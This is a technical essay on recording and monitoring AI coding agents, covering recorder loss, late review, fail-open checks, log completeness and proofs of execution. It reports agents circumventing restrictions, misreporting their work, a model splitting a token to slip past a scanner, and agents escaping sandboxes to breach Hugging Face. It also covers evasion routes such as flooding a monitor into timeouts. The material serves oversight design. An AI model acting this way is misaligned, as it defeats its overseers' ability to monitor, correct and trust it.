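Tetragon's throttling notice gives the control group and the time, so a reviewer knows whose record has a gap and when it began. An operator can send such a notice to a person as a security alert, preferably by a separate route, because a full buffer could otherwise drop the alert too. With this alert, the loss no longer goes unnoticed, even if the agent understands the recorder perfectly.

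Most of these alerts would probably come from accidental losses. Suppose honest builds cause a loss in one session out of 100, and an agent causes one deliberately in one session out of 100,000. Then 100,000 sessions would produce about 1,000 alerts, only one of them from a deliberate loss. If each alert started an investigation into the agent's motives, the staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

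An easier response is to mark that part of the record as incomplete and check the files and outside services the agent could have changed. The operator can then repeat the build in a sandbox with fewer processes running at once. If the recorder keeps up, the new record will show what the build normally does, but it can't prove that the agent did nothing else during the original gap.

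## Late review, and when a monitor may hold an action

A complete record can still reach its reviewer too late. Suppose an agent deletes a production database at 10:00, the recorder captures the command, and a reviewer reads the record at 10:30. The review is late because it comes after the action has taken effect, but there is no gap because nothing is missing from the record. A larger buffer or another probe won't make the review any earlier. Either someone has to review actions sooner, or the monitor has to hold them until it has checked them.

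### Exposure

Suppose an agent takes r actions a minute, and d minutes pass between an action and the moment when someone could stop the agent. In that time the agent takes

E = r × d

further actions, and this number is the operator's exposure. An agent that takes 10 actions a minute has taken 300 more by the time of a review 30 minutes later. Twenty such agents following the same bad instruction have taken 6,000.

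The delay d includes the time it takes for the record to arrive, the monitor to judge it, and a person to read the alert and stop the agent. The slowest of these steps matters most. If the monitor takes 30 seconds and the staff take 30 minutes, doubling the monitor's speed shortens the delay by less than one percent.

Exposure counts actions without measuring the harm they do. Most of the 300 actions may be harmless, while the deletion at 10:00 did all its damage before the count began. An operator should compare the delay with the time the harm takes. Stopping an agent after 30 minutes prevents more than 90 percent of the damage if the agent would have corrupted a dataset steadily over six hours, but none of it if the agent deleted the dataset with one command.

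### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that these agents can access some of the company's internal systems and read the code behind their own safeguards. The monitor is another language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls, their outputs and the chain of thought (the reasoning the agent's model writes out before it acts).

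Within 30 minutes after an interaction ends, the monitor assigns it a category and a severity level, and alerts OpenAI's safety and security teams if something looks wrong. Staff see only the interactions it flags, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read. In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, led to alerts of moderate severity, and many of these came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

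Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, reports that the most common problems the monitor found, each in less than one percent of traffic, were agents working around restrictions, misreporting what they had done and hiding their doubts from the user. More rarely, agents sent data to unapproved services or destroyed it. OpenAI concluded that its models were too eager to finish the task and found no sign of goals beyond it. It reduced workarounds by rewriting a developer prompt that had encouraged them. Late review suits this kind of correction well because the new prompt protects every later session.

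Late review protects the current session much less, because the 30 minutes start only when the interaction ends. If a session lasts four hours at 10 actions a minute, the agent can follow a bad action in the first minute with almost 2,400 more before the review begins. The delay between an action and its review therefore grows as agents work for longer, even if the monitor is as fast as before. OpenAI said it wanted to shorten the delay and eventually check high-risk actions before they run, especially where a single step could do irreversible harm.

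### What 99.9 percent measures

OpenAI's monitor covered more than 99.9 percent of the traffic from its internal coding agents. According to Tarre, the rest came mainly from custom or local setups, which OpenAI was working to include. Faster review would not have caught problems in this remaining traffic, because the monitor didn't cover it.

The 99.9 percent figure measures coverage, not detection. To detect a bad session, the monitor has to receive it and recognise it as bad. If it recognises 60 percent of the bad sessions it receives, and bad sessions are equally common in covered and uncovered traffic, it detects 0.999 × 0.6, or about 59.9 percent, of all bad sessions. Covering the last 0.1 percent of traffic would raise that to 60 percent.

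OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. It reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. But employees report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtler cases. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI described the test as easier than real deployments in several respects. When testers later told GPT-6 Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

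The 0.1 percent of traffic that goes unmonitored may carry a larger share of the risk, because people build custom setups for unusual work and the agents in them may have unusual access. If half of all serious misbehaviour happened in that traffic, even a perfect monitor of the rest would miss half. The number of unmonitored sessions may also be large. If OpenAI counts traffic in sessions and the total is ten million, 0.1 percent is 10,000 sessions.

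The percentage also depends on which traffic is counted in the total. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors of written reasoning did not run on these tests. The tests were not ordinary coding work by staff, so the coverage figure for coding agents could have stayed at 99.9 percent. The same article describes the earlier coverage more loosely, as "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage".

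### What OpenAI changed

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to work alone, but they left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and used the same server to reach the internet. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is favourable because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at detecting such behaviour. Still, a review that came hours late could have prevented the breach.

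An alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what these observations meant. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on 19 July, about seven weeks after the team's observations, and most of that delay came from poor communication between people.

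OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. Severe alerts page researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that takes 10 actions a minute can take another 300 before that deadline. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

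Some of OpenAI's monitors can already stop work without waiting for staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that follows a session as it develops, pauses it if the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes extending automatic stopping to customers, with classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT or Codex may then ask the user to review the action, while a task run through the API stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

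OpenAI does not say whether every tool call waits for these classifiers. If they run alongside the agent and take six seconds, an agent taking 10 actions a minute can complete one action before they finish, instead of 300. That is a large improvement, but a single action can still do serious damage, such as deleting the database.

### When the check gives no answer

A monitor that holds an action also needs a rule for what happens to the action if the monitor crashes or takes too long. If the monitor fails open, the action proceeds unchecked and the agent keeps working. If it fails closed, the action does not run. This prevents unchecked actions but makes the agent depend on the monitor, which the rule of non-interference was meant to avoid.

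Suppose a check returns a result 99.9 percent of the time, its failures are independent, and an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session. About 18 percent of sessions (1 − 0.999^200) would then contain at least one unchecked call or needless block, depending on whether the system allows or blocks calls when the check fails. Real outages last for a while, so they would probably affect fewer sessions but many more calls in each.

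The same choice arises when a recorder cannot record. The Linux audit system has a kernel setting for such failures, for example when its queue overflows or memory runs out. The kernel can ignore the failure, write a warning to its log or halt the machine. Ignoring and warning are both fail-open, although the administrator can at least learn from a warning that the record has a gap. The audit service has similar settings for a full disk.

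The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, leaves much of this choice to the organisation. Under its control AU-5, an organisation must alert designated people within a set time when audit logging fails, and must take whatever further actions it has specified, such as overwriting the oldest records or shutting down the system. An optional enhancement requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, unless another way of logging is available. An operator can therefore meet the basic control with a system that fails open, as long as the failure raises an alarm. Failing closed can be less drastic for an agent than for a whole machine, because the harness can hold the agent's next tool call and leave everything else running.

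In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), Malomgré and Simoens propose making the choice according to risk. An agent proposes an action, and a separate evaluator returns a safety score and an estimate of its own uncertainty. An enforcement layer then allows the action, blocks it, asks for a revision or escalates it. If the evaluator exceeds its time limit, the enforcement layer blocks high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations and the use of privileged tools, and opens a priority case for auditors. It may let lower-risk actions go ahead, but it must log and escalate them. If the evaluator keeps failing, the whole system switches to a reduced mode.

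The proposal limits the damage from either kind of failure, but a simpler rule has to assign each action a risk level when the evaluator has not answered. An agent could also get around the check by flooding the evaluator with requests. This could cause timeouts, and the fail-open part would then let the agent's lower-risk actions run unchecked. An operator should treat a run of timeouts as an alarm, like a run of dropped events.

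Malomgré and Simoens tested the design in two demonstrations. In one, an assistant drafted replies to hospital patients, and the enforcement layer at first escalated nine of 15 cases. After two rule updates, it escalated none, allowing nine and blocking six. This demonstration shows that the parts work together on a fixed set of cases, but it does not test the timeout rule under load. Malomgré and Simoens list latency among the questions for further study.

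### How coding agents handle a timeout

Claude Code's synchronous hooks fail open by default on most systems. If a hook before a tool call runs a shell command, sends a web request or calls an MCP tool, Claude Code waits up to ten minutes for it. If the hook hasn't finished by then, Claude Code cancels it and passes the tool call to its normal permission checks. Those checks may still stop the call or prompt the user, but a policy check that hangs delays the call by ten minutes without blocking it.

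A hook can also fail for reasons other than delay. Anthropic warns that if an administrator mistypes the path to a script, the hook never runs and the action normally goes ahead with an error notice. To block an action, the script has to end with exit code 2 or return a decision in the required format. Exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix, normally lets the action go ahead.

For shell commands and web requests, an operator can reverse this by setting `onFailure` to `block`, so that a missing script, a timeout or invalid output stops the tool call. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving out the script and asking Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls`, which Claude Code should then block.

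Other checks from the same company can instead block an action when they fail to return an answer. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a callback hook that exceeds its time limit blocks the tool call. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier can deny tool calls. The documentation mentions denials without a verdict from the classifier, so at least some missing verdicts block the call.

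*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a pre-action check in OpenAI's Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. It has to ask permission to act outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers instead of the user, after considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effect. The paper does not describe what happens if this reviewer fails to answer.

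| Check | Does the action wait? | If the check times out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook running a command or web request, default on most systems | Yes, up to 10 minutes | Normal permission checks decide |
| The same hook with `onFailure` set to `block` | Yes, up to 10 minutes by default | The call is blocked |
| Claude Code background hook | No | It could not have blocked the call |
| Agent SDK callback hook | Yes | The call is blocked |
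| Codex Auto-review | Yes, outside the sandbox | Not described |

An operator who runs several of these products can't assume that an enabled check works the same way in each. The only reliable way to learn what a product does when its check fails is to break the check on purpose, as Wu does with new monitoring checks, and see whether the agent's next action runs.

### Holding only irreversible actions

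A common compromise is to hold only actions that nobody can undo and to review everything else later. This avoids most of the delay if such actions are rare. Auto-review gives an idea of how much, although it checks actions that would leave the sandbox rather than those that can't be undone. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

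Suppose the agent takes 10 actions a minute without review, and each review adds five seconds. The 10,000 actions alone take almost 17 hours. Reviewing 720 of them would add one hour, or 6 percent, while reviewing all of them would add almost 14 hours.

Holding fewer actions can also improve safety, because users look for ways around constant interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. A Python program can delete files, upload data or start other programs, so this exception removes most of the protection.

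Held actions still need a correct verdict. In tests with artificial cases, Auto-review rejected 90.3 percent of harmful actions by an overeager agent, such as transferring data without permission or weakening security. If an agent attempted three such actions and the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.903³, or about 26 percent. Codex limits the number of attempts by ending the session after repeated rejections. Auto-review did better against malicious instructions planted in outside content, rejecting 99.3 percent of actions in the three categories that Trębacz and colleagues combined: running an attacker's code, revealing secrets and uploading data.

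Sorting actions by whether they can be undone is harder than enforcing a sandbox. The operating system can detect whether a command tries to write outside a folder, but not whether its effects are permanent. An agent might delete a day's unsaved work inside the sandbox without any review, while many requests to act outside it are routine network calls. The text of a command is also a poor guide to whether it can be undone. `rm -rf build` may remove only files that the next build will recreate, and `npm test` could run a script that empties a database.

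Claude Code's hook filters show what text matching can and can't catch. An operator can limit a check to commands that match `rm *`. The filter finds `rm` even inside a longer command, and the check also runs when Claude Code can't determine what a command will run. But a Python script can delete the same files without using `rm`. Anthropic calls the filter best-effort and recommends the permission system for firm rules.

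Even a good classifier would miss some irreversible actions and hold some actions that could have gone ahead. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are irreversible, and a classifier holds 95 percent of them and 2 percent of the rest. It holds 19 irreversible actions and about 200 reversible ones, and one irreversible action runs unchecked. The operator can lower the threshold to catch that one, but the classifier will then hold more reversible actions too.

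Another option is to make fewer actions irreversible. An operator can back up a database before the session, or queue outgoing email for half an hour. The agent carries on, and a late reviewer can still restore the data or cancel the message. This works only where the operator controls the system that carries out the action. A payment or a message sent through someone else's service may take effect at once.

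### Small steps that add up

A check on individual actions can also approve every step of a harmful sequence. OpenAI gives an example from its internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner blocked one of the model's commands because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model stated in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

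A monitor that reads the whole session can recognise such a sequence, especially when the model writes down its purpose. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which this model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor and other safeguards in place. The safeguards together caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed case was a command that would have killed every process the agent was allowed to kill on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out before running, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

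A review of the whole session can reveal a pattern only after several steps have run. An operator who wants protection from both kinds of harm therefore needs a quick check on single irreversible actions as well as this slower review. In the Hugging Face incident, the first message on the package server was posted on 12 May, and in it an agent only asked whether other agents had found a missing file. A rule that held irreversible actions would probably have let the message through. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, which left two months in which a slower review could have revealed the pattern.

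Running totals can catch some sequences sooner. A harness could add up how much data a session has sent out and hold the next upload once the total passes a limit, even if each upload is small. But the agents in the July incident pooled their work across separate sessions, so an operator would also need totals for each destination and each set of credentials.

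## What a complete record means and what can be guaranteed

A running total of an agent's uploads is correct only if the record contains every upload. A record is complete if it contains every action within a stated boundary. The boundary is necessary because no recorder captures everything an agent causes. An auditor could check a boundary such as "every tool call that Claude Code made on this machine in March", but not one as broad as "everything our agents do".

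A record is complete if it contains every action, even if it is a plain text file that anyone can edit. Integrity is a separate property, which means that nobody has altered the record since the recorder wrote it. A log with strong cryptographic protection may still lack half the actions.

### Drawing the boundary

Financial auditors test a company's books for occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (no events are missing). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies this distinction to agents. To test completeness, an auditor starts from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation of a payment, and looks for the matching entry in the books, because starting from the books would test only occurrence.

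Zhao and colleagues argue that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding whether the claim is true. In their example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". They narrow this to external emails the agent sent in March that had attachments. The narrower claim doesn't cover emails without attachments, but an auditor can test it.

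The boundary should also specify how much detail the record holds. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. The log may be a complete list of calls, but it is of little use to an investigator who needs to know which customers' data the agent read.

### A three-line hash chain

Many logs protect their integrity with a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same value. In a chain, the value for each line depends on that line and on the value before it:

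h_i = H(h_(i−1), line i).

Suppose an agent deletes 2 files, then 40, then 5, and the recorder writes one line for each deletion. A toy function starts from 0 and, for each line, multiplies the previous value by 3, adds the number of files and keeps the last two digits.

| | True record | Second line altered | Deletion of 40 files never written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 2 files, value 02 | 2 files, value 02 | 2 files, value 02 |
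| Line 2 | 40 files, value 46 | 4 files, value 46 (should be 10) | 5 files, value 11 |
| Line 3 | 5 files, value 43 | 5 files, value 43 | No third line |
| Does the chain verify? | Yes | No | Yes |

If someone changes 40 to 4, the value on that line no longer matches. Changing the value to 10 as well only moves the mismatch to the third line, which should then have the value 35. But if the recorder dropped the deletion of 40 files before writing it, the chain has two correct lines and nothing to show that a third is missing.

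Line numbers that the recorder assigns as it writes can't reveal events lost before then. eAudit's probes assign numbers earlier, but these still can't reveal an event that never reached a probe.

A hash chain will also verify if someone who can rewrite the log deletes the last lines, or changes a line and recalculates every value after it. To detect this, someone the forger can't influence must hold a copy of the latest value made before the tampering.

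A crash can also remove lines from the end of a record, with no forger involved. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and stores its decisions in a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm each write before the data was safely on disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received vanished from the record, but all five chains still passed verification.

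### Why stronger cryptography doesn't help

Zhao and colleagues prove that signing log entries cannot close this gap. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with approval, and logs them. In another possible history, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict. "Every email had approval" is true only in the first history, so the only sound verdict is that the claim is undecidable from the log. Signatures and hash chains don't help because they cover only the entries that were logged.

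To check whether an agent's log is complete, an auditor needs a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes, such as a mail gateway's log. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four. This proves that the agent's log is incomplete only if the gateway's log is accurate, which an auditor would have to establish separately.

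One email with no logged approval refutes such a claim if the log of approvals is complete, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every email the agent sent.

Zhao and colleagues report a similar result from an experiment with a real harness. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The outside log comes from *Hearsay* (2026), in which a separate process records every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. Without a trustworthy outside log, an auditor may still be able to use several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing, but can't identify them.

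### Complete mediation

Computer security has an older and stricter ideal. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data or another resource. It had to resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the name complete mediation to the principle that every access must be checked for authority. The principle holds in practice only if no program can bypass the check.

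A mediator can also produce a complete record. If it records each action before allowing it, and no action can bypass the mediator, then every action that happens will have a record.

Best-effort capture can't guarantee a complete record because the kernel carries out a call even when the recorder drops the event. Best-effort recorders also leave some routes unmonitored, such as the one the nightly cron job took.

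A probe on every route would still not guarantee a complete record. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) distinguishes Linux's security hooks, which run before an operation and can refuse it, from tracepoints, which can only observe it. A recorder on a tracepoint therefore can't stop an action it fails to record, while one on a security hook can, but only if its developers programmed it to refuse the operation when it can't write the record.

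Checking every action doesn't guarantee a record either. Shaw describes an agent authorisation system that blocks a tool call if it can't reach a decision, but writes the audit entry only after returning the decision. A crash between those two steps can lose the entry, even though the system checked the call.

### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, bring complete mediation and recording together in a design for agents. It gives different components separate powers:

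1. The Planner, which includes the agent's model, proposes an action. The design allows for the possibility that an attacker has hijacked it.
2. The Gateway compares the proposal with a contract that lists what the agent may do, and signs its decision.
3. If the Gateway allows the action, the Effector prepares to carry it out. The Effector is the only component with credentials to make lasting changes.
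4. Before making a change, the Effector sends an event to the Recorder and waits.
5. The Recorder seals the event, which means that it signs the event and adds it to a hash chain. It then returns a receipt.
6. The Effector makes the change.

Afterwards a validator checks that the signatures and the chain are valid, that each recorded change had permission, and that no change followed a refusal. If everything passes, the system can issue a certificate for the whole run.

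The validator can examine only the events in the log, so the certificate rests on an assumption that Rhodes and Kang call trace completeness. For every lasting change or external effect m inside the boundary, the log must contain an event e such that

Observe(e, m) and Seal(e) < Commit(m).

In words, e describes m, and the Recorder sealed e before m took effect. The probability that this fails is ε_tc.

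Rhodes and Kang derive the assumption, for lasting changes, from how the design assigns credentials. Only the Effector can make a lasting change, and it waits for a receipt before each one. Nobody can forge a receipt as long as the Recorder's signing key is safe. Every lasting change therefore has an earlier event in the log.

The derivation is sound, but it moves the difficulty to the credentials. If the agent finds a database password in an old configuration file, it can change the database without the Effector, and the log will still verify. Rhodes and Kang count this case in ε_tc. They bound the chance that an attacker produces a valid log that hides a violation:

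chance of a hidden violation ≤ cryptographic terms + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

ε_dep is the chance that an action used an undeclared input, which could change the result of a later replay, and ε_clock covers faults in the Recorder's clock. Good keys and hash functions make the cryptographic terms negligible, but they can't reduce ε_tc, which depends on how well the operator controls passwords and access rights. Rhodes and Kang give no value for ε_tc. If it were 1 percent, the guarantee could be no higher than 99 percent.

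The derivation also covers less than the assumption, because it deals only with lasting changes, while the assumption includes external effects. For example, an agent that reads a secret and sends it out in a web request may change nothing inside the boundary. To cover that case, an operator would have to give the Effector sole control of the network as well.

In tests, the validator rejected all 10,000 logs with simulated bypasses of the Gateway and all 10,000 with altered events. The simulated bypasses were writes that appeared in the log without a valid permission. If a write had never reached the log, the validator would have had nothing to reject, so the tests provide little evidence about ε_tc.

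### Delay and availability

Rhodes and Kang compared their prototype with direct tool calls, averaging 1,000 trials for each workload.

| Workload | Direct calls | Proof of Execution | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five steps in sequence | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The percentages differ widely, but the added time is always about 2.7 milliseconds. That delay on each of 200 separate tool calls would add about half a second to a session, which is less time than many single model replies take. But the prototype ran on one machine, and a Recorder on another server would add a network round trip to every change.

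Reduced availability is probably the greater drawback, though Rhodes and Kang didn't measure it. If the Recorder stops, the Effector gets no receipts, and the agent can't change anything. If the Gateway and the Recorder each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, the agent would be unable to make changes for about 17 hours a year.

Shaw's tests of Oathpost show more about what happens during a failure. With its normal settings, Oathpost stores each decision safely before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw sent it 30 requests a second while crashing, freezing or slowing the components it depends on, or filling the disk. Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault, with five runs of each, and did five more runs without a fault. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no answer. Every decision a client received was in the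 record exactly once.

The drawback was that the service stopped making decisions when it couldn't record them. About 92 percent of the requests sent while the database was down after a crash never received a decision. The client can then refuse the tool call, which is called failing closed, or let it run and note the missing decision in a local journal. Oathpost's default is to let it run. Shaw also made 17,810 calls through the client software, and no call set to fail closed ran without a recorded permission.

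Recording first also produces entries for actions that never took place. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no answer although the record contained a decision for them, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. In the auditors' terms, the design improves completeness but makes occurrence somewhat less certain. An entry proves that the service allowed a call, but not that the call ran.

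Throughput limits which actions an operator can record this way. Each Oathpost customer has one chain, and writing an event locks it for about 13 milliseconds. With 99 percent of answers arriving within half a second, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second across five repetitions, which ranged from 19.4 to 63.9. At 10 tool calls a minute per agent, the median is enough for about 350 agents. But the 521 kernel events that AgentSight recorded from a single sequence of actions would take about nine seconds to write at the median rate. Recording first is therefore practical for tool calls but not for every system call on a busy machine.

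The distance to the database matters even more. When Shaw delayed traffic to it by 50 milliseconds in each direction, the service delivered only about one decision a second.

All of this ran on one laptop, and Shaw built both the service and the program that checked it. The faults did not include a power failure. Shaw also assumed that every tool call goes through the service, so the results cover loss but not blind spots.

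### Integrity without completeness

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder meant to produce a record that two organisations in a dispute could both trust. The recorder links events in a hash chain, groups them into batches and publishes a 32-byte summary of each batch on a public blockchain, where neither side can rewrite it. This adds about 48 microseconds to a typical event.

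In tests, the full system detected every planted edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to present a second version of the history. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed changes to the last line because there was no later line to expose them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. Their guarantee covers only recorded events; it is "not that all events reach the recorder". If an action bypasses the gateway where the recorder sits, the log contains no trace of it. If someone suppresses an event before its batch closes, nobody can detect this from the log alone. A missing batch is detectable because each batch's summary depends on the one before it. Once an intruder controls the whole machine, nobody can trust the entries the machine writes after that.

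Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator hadn't replaced the gateway with a version that records less. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, though not impossible, and they leave it to future work.

### Complete detection without a complete record

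Galletta's BPFence is a policy monitor that runs inside the Linux kernel. One of its policies kills a process that reads a private SSH key, connects to port 22 (the usual port for logging in to another machine) and then tries to start a program. Each step is ordinary by itself, so the monitor has to keep track of the earlier ones.

Galletta proves that such monitors are complete, meaning that they detect every sequence of events that violates the policy. The proof assumes that every relevant event reaches the monitor, which is what a recorder's operator would most like to prove. It also assumes that at least one event arrives after each deadline in the policy, so that the monitor can detect that the deadline has passed.

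According to Galletta, the condition about loss holds if the hooks are in place before any relevant event occurs. This is plausible for hooks that can block, because the check runs as part of the system call, with no buffer between the event and the decision. But if a process read the key before BPFence started, its later connection would look harmless. Galletta also assumes that the attacker doesn't actively try to evade the policy, although the software defends against two evasion tricks.

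BPFence can detect every violation of a policy without keeping a full record. For the SSH policy, it stores only whether a process has read a key and whether it has connected afterwards. This keeps the overhead fairly low. With a policy that included the SSH rule, a web server handled 5.5 percent fewer requests a second. But the monitor doesn't record which other files the process opened, so investigators can't use it to find out later.

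### Five levels of guarantee

The guarantees an operator can give range from none to a record of every action before it happens.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Very little, but a missing entry proves nothing | Claude Code's telemetry export by default |
| Loss counted | Every event reaches a probe that numbers it, and the count survives | Counters and an alarm | eAudit's sequence numbers |
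| No loss up to a tested load | The real load, hardware and software resemble those in the test, and the reader keeps running | Spare processor time, and a new test after each major change | eAudit on seven test programs |
| Every action through one gateway | The agent has no other route or credentials | Some delay to each action, work to close other routes, and a halt if the gateway fails | A tool gateway with all other routes closed |
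| Record before act | The gateway's assumptions, and storage that survives a crash | A wait for storage, refused actions when it fails, and entries for actions that never ran | Proof of Execution |

The levels address different faults. Counters and load tests deal with lost events, while a single gateway removes blind spots. A gateway can still lose records. Shaw cites a language-model gateway whose first asynchronous audit queue silently lost data in production. An operator who relies on a gateway should therefore also use counters and load tests.

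A monitor that must never make the agent wait can reach the third level at most. Both higher levels make the agent depend on another component, which non-interference rules out. An operator can still use different levels for different actions. For example, tool calls that change production systems could wait for a record, while a kernel recorder captures the underlying system calls and counts any it drops. The operator could then claim that the record contains every production change made through the gateway, and state how many system calls the recorder dropped.

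### Losing one event in a thousand

A loss of 0.1 percent sounds small. If a recorder loses each event independently with probability q, the chance that it records all n events of a session is

(1 − q)^n.

For q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Nearly two-thirds of such sessions would be missing at least one event.

| Loss per event | 100 events | 1,000 events | 10,000 events |
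|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% complete | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To record 99 percent of 1,000-event sessions in full, the recorder could lose only about one event in 100,000.

How much lost events matter depends on what the record is used to show. If an agent deleted a database with one command, the chance that the record is missing that event is still only 0.1 percent. A recorder with that loss rate is therefore good for finding an action that produced an event. It is much worse for showing that a session contained nothing else, because that requires every event.

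Losses tend to come in bursts, which leaves more sessions intact than independent losses would. Suppose an operator has 1,000 sessions of 1,000 events each, and the recorder loses 1,000 events in total. If the losses are independent, about 632 sessions are incomplete. If a few overloads cause 10 sessions to lose 100 events each, only those 10 are incomplete. The operator could use a drop counter for each session to identify the complete ones, so counting losses is valuable even if the operator can't prevent them.

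### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." over their lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system once it is in use. As Shaw notes, Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

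None of these articles requires a complete record of an agent's actions, sets a maximum loss rate, or requires an action to wait until its record is safe. Zhao and colleagues add that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A system that regularly lost important events might still fail to comply, since its logs would no longer serve their purpose.

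Whether the rules apply to an agent depends on what it is for. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that fixes failing tests usually wouldn't.

The logging rules don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the logging articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the standalone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I (Data Protection Report, 2026).

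Standards bodies are using the time to work out the details. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common requirements and an information model for logs. Zhao and colleagues cite an ISO project record from September 2026 that lists it as a final draft, in the approval stage since 28 August. The European standard written for the AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is further behind. It entered its enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft, on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

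Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* says the European draft includes risk management activities to identify which events should be logged. Under that approach, even a log with no lost entries would be complete only relative to the events the company had chosen.

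## Counting the actions that no log recorded

An operator who can't prevent every gap may still be able to measure how much is missing. Integrity checks such as signatures and hash chains don't help, because they cover only the entries that a recorder wrote, as Zhao and colleagues showed. Operators usually rely on drop counters, sequence numbers or planted test events, but each can miss an action that took an unmonitored route. The statistical method capture-recapture can sometimes estimate the number of such actions.

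### Counters, numbers and planted events

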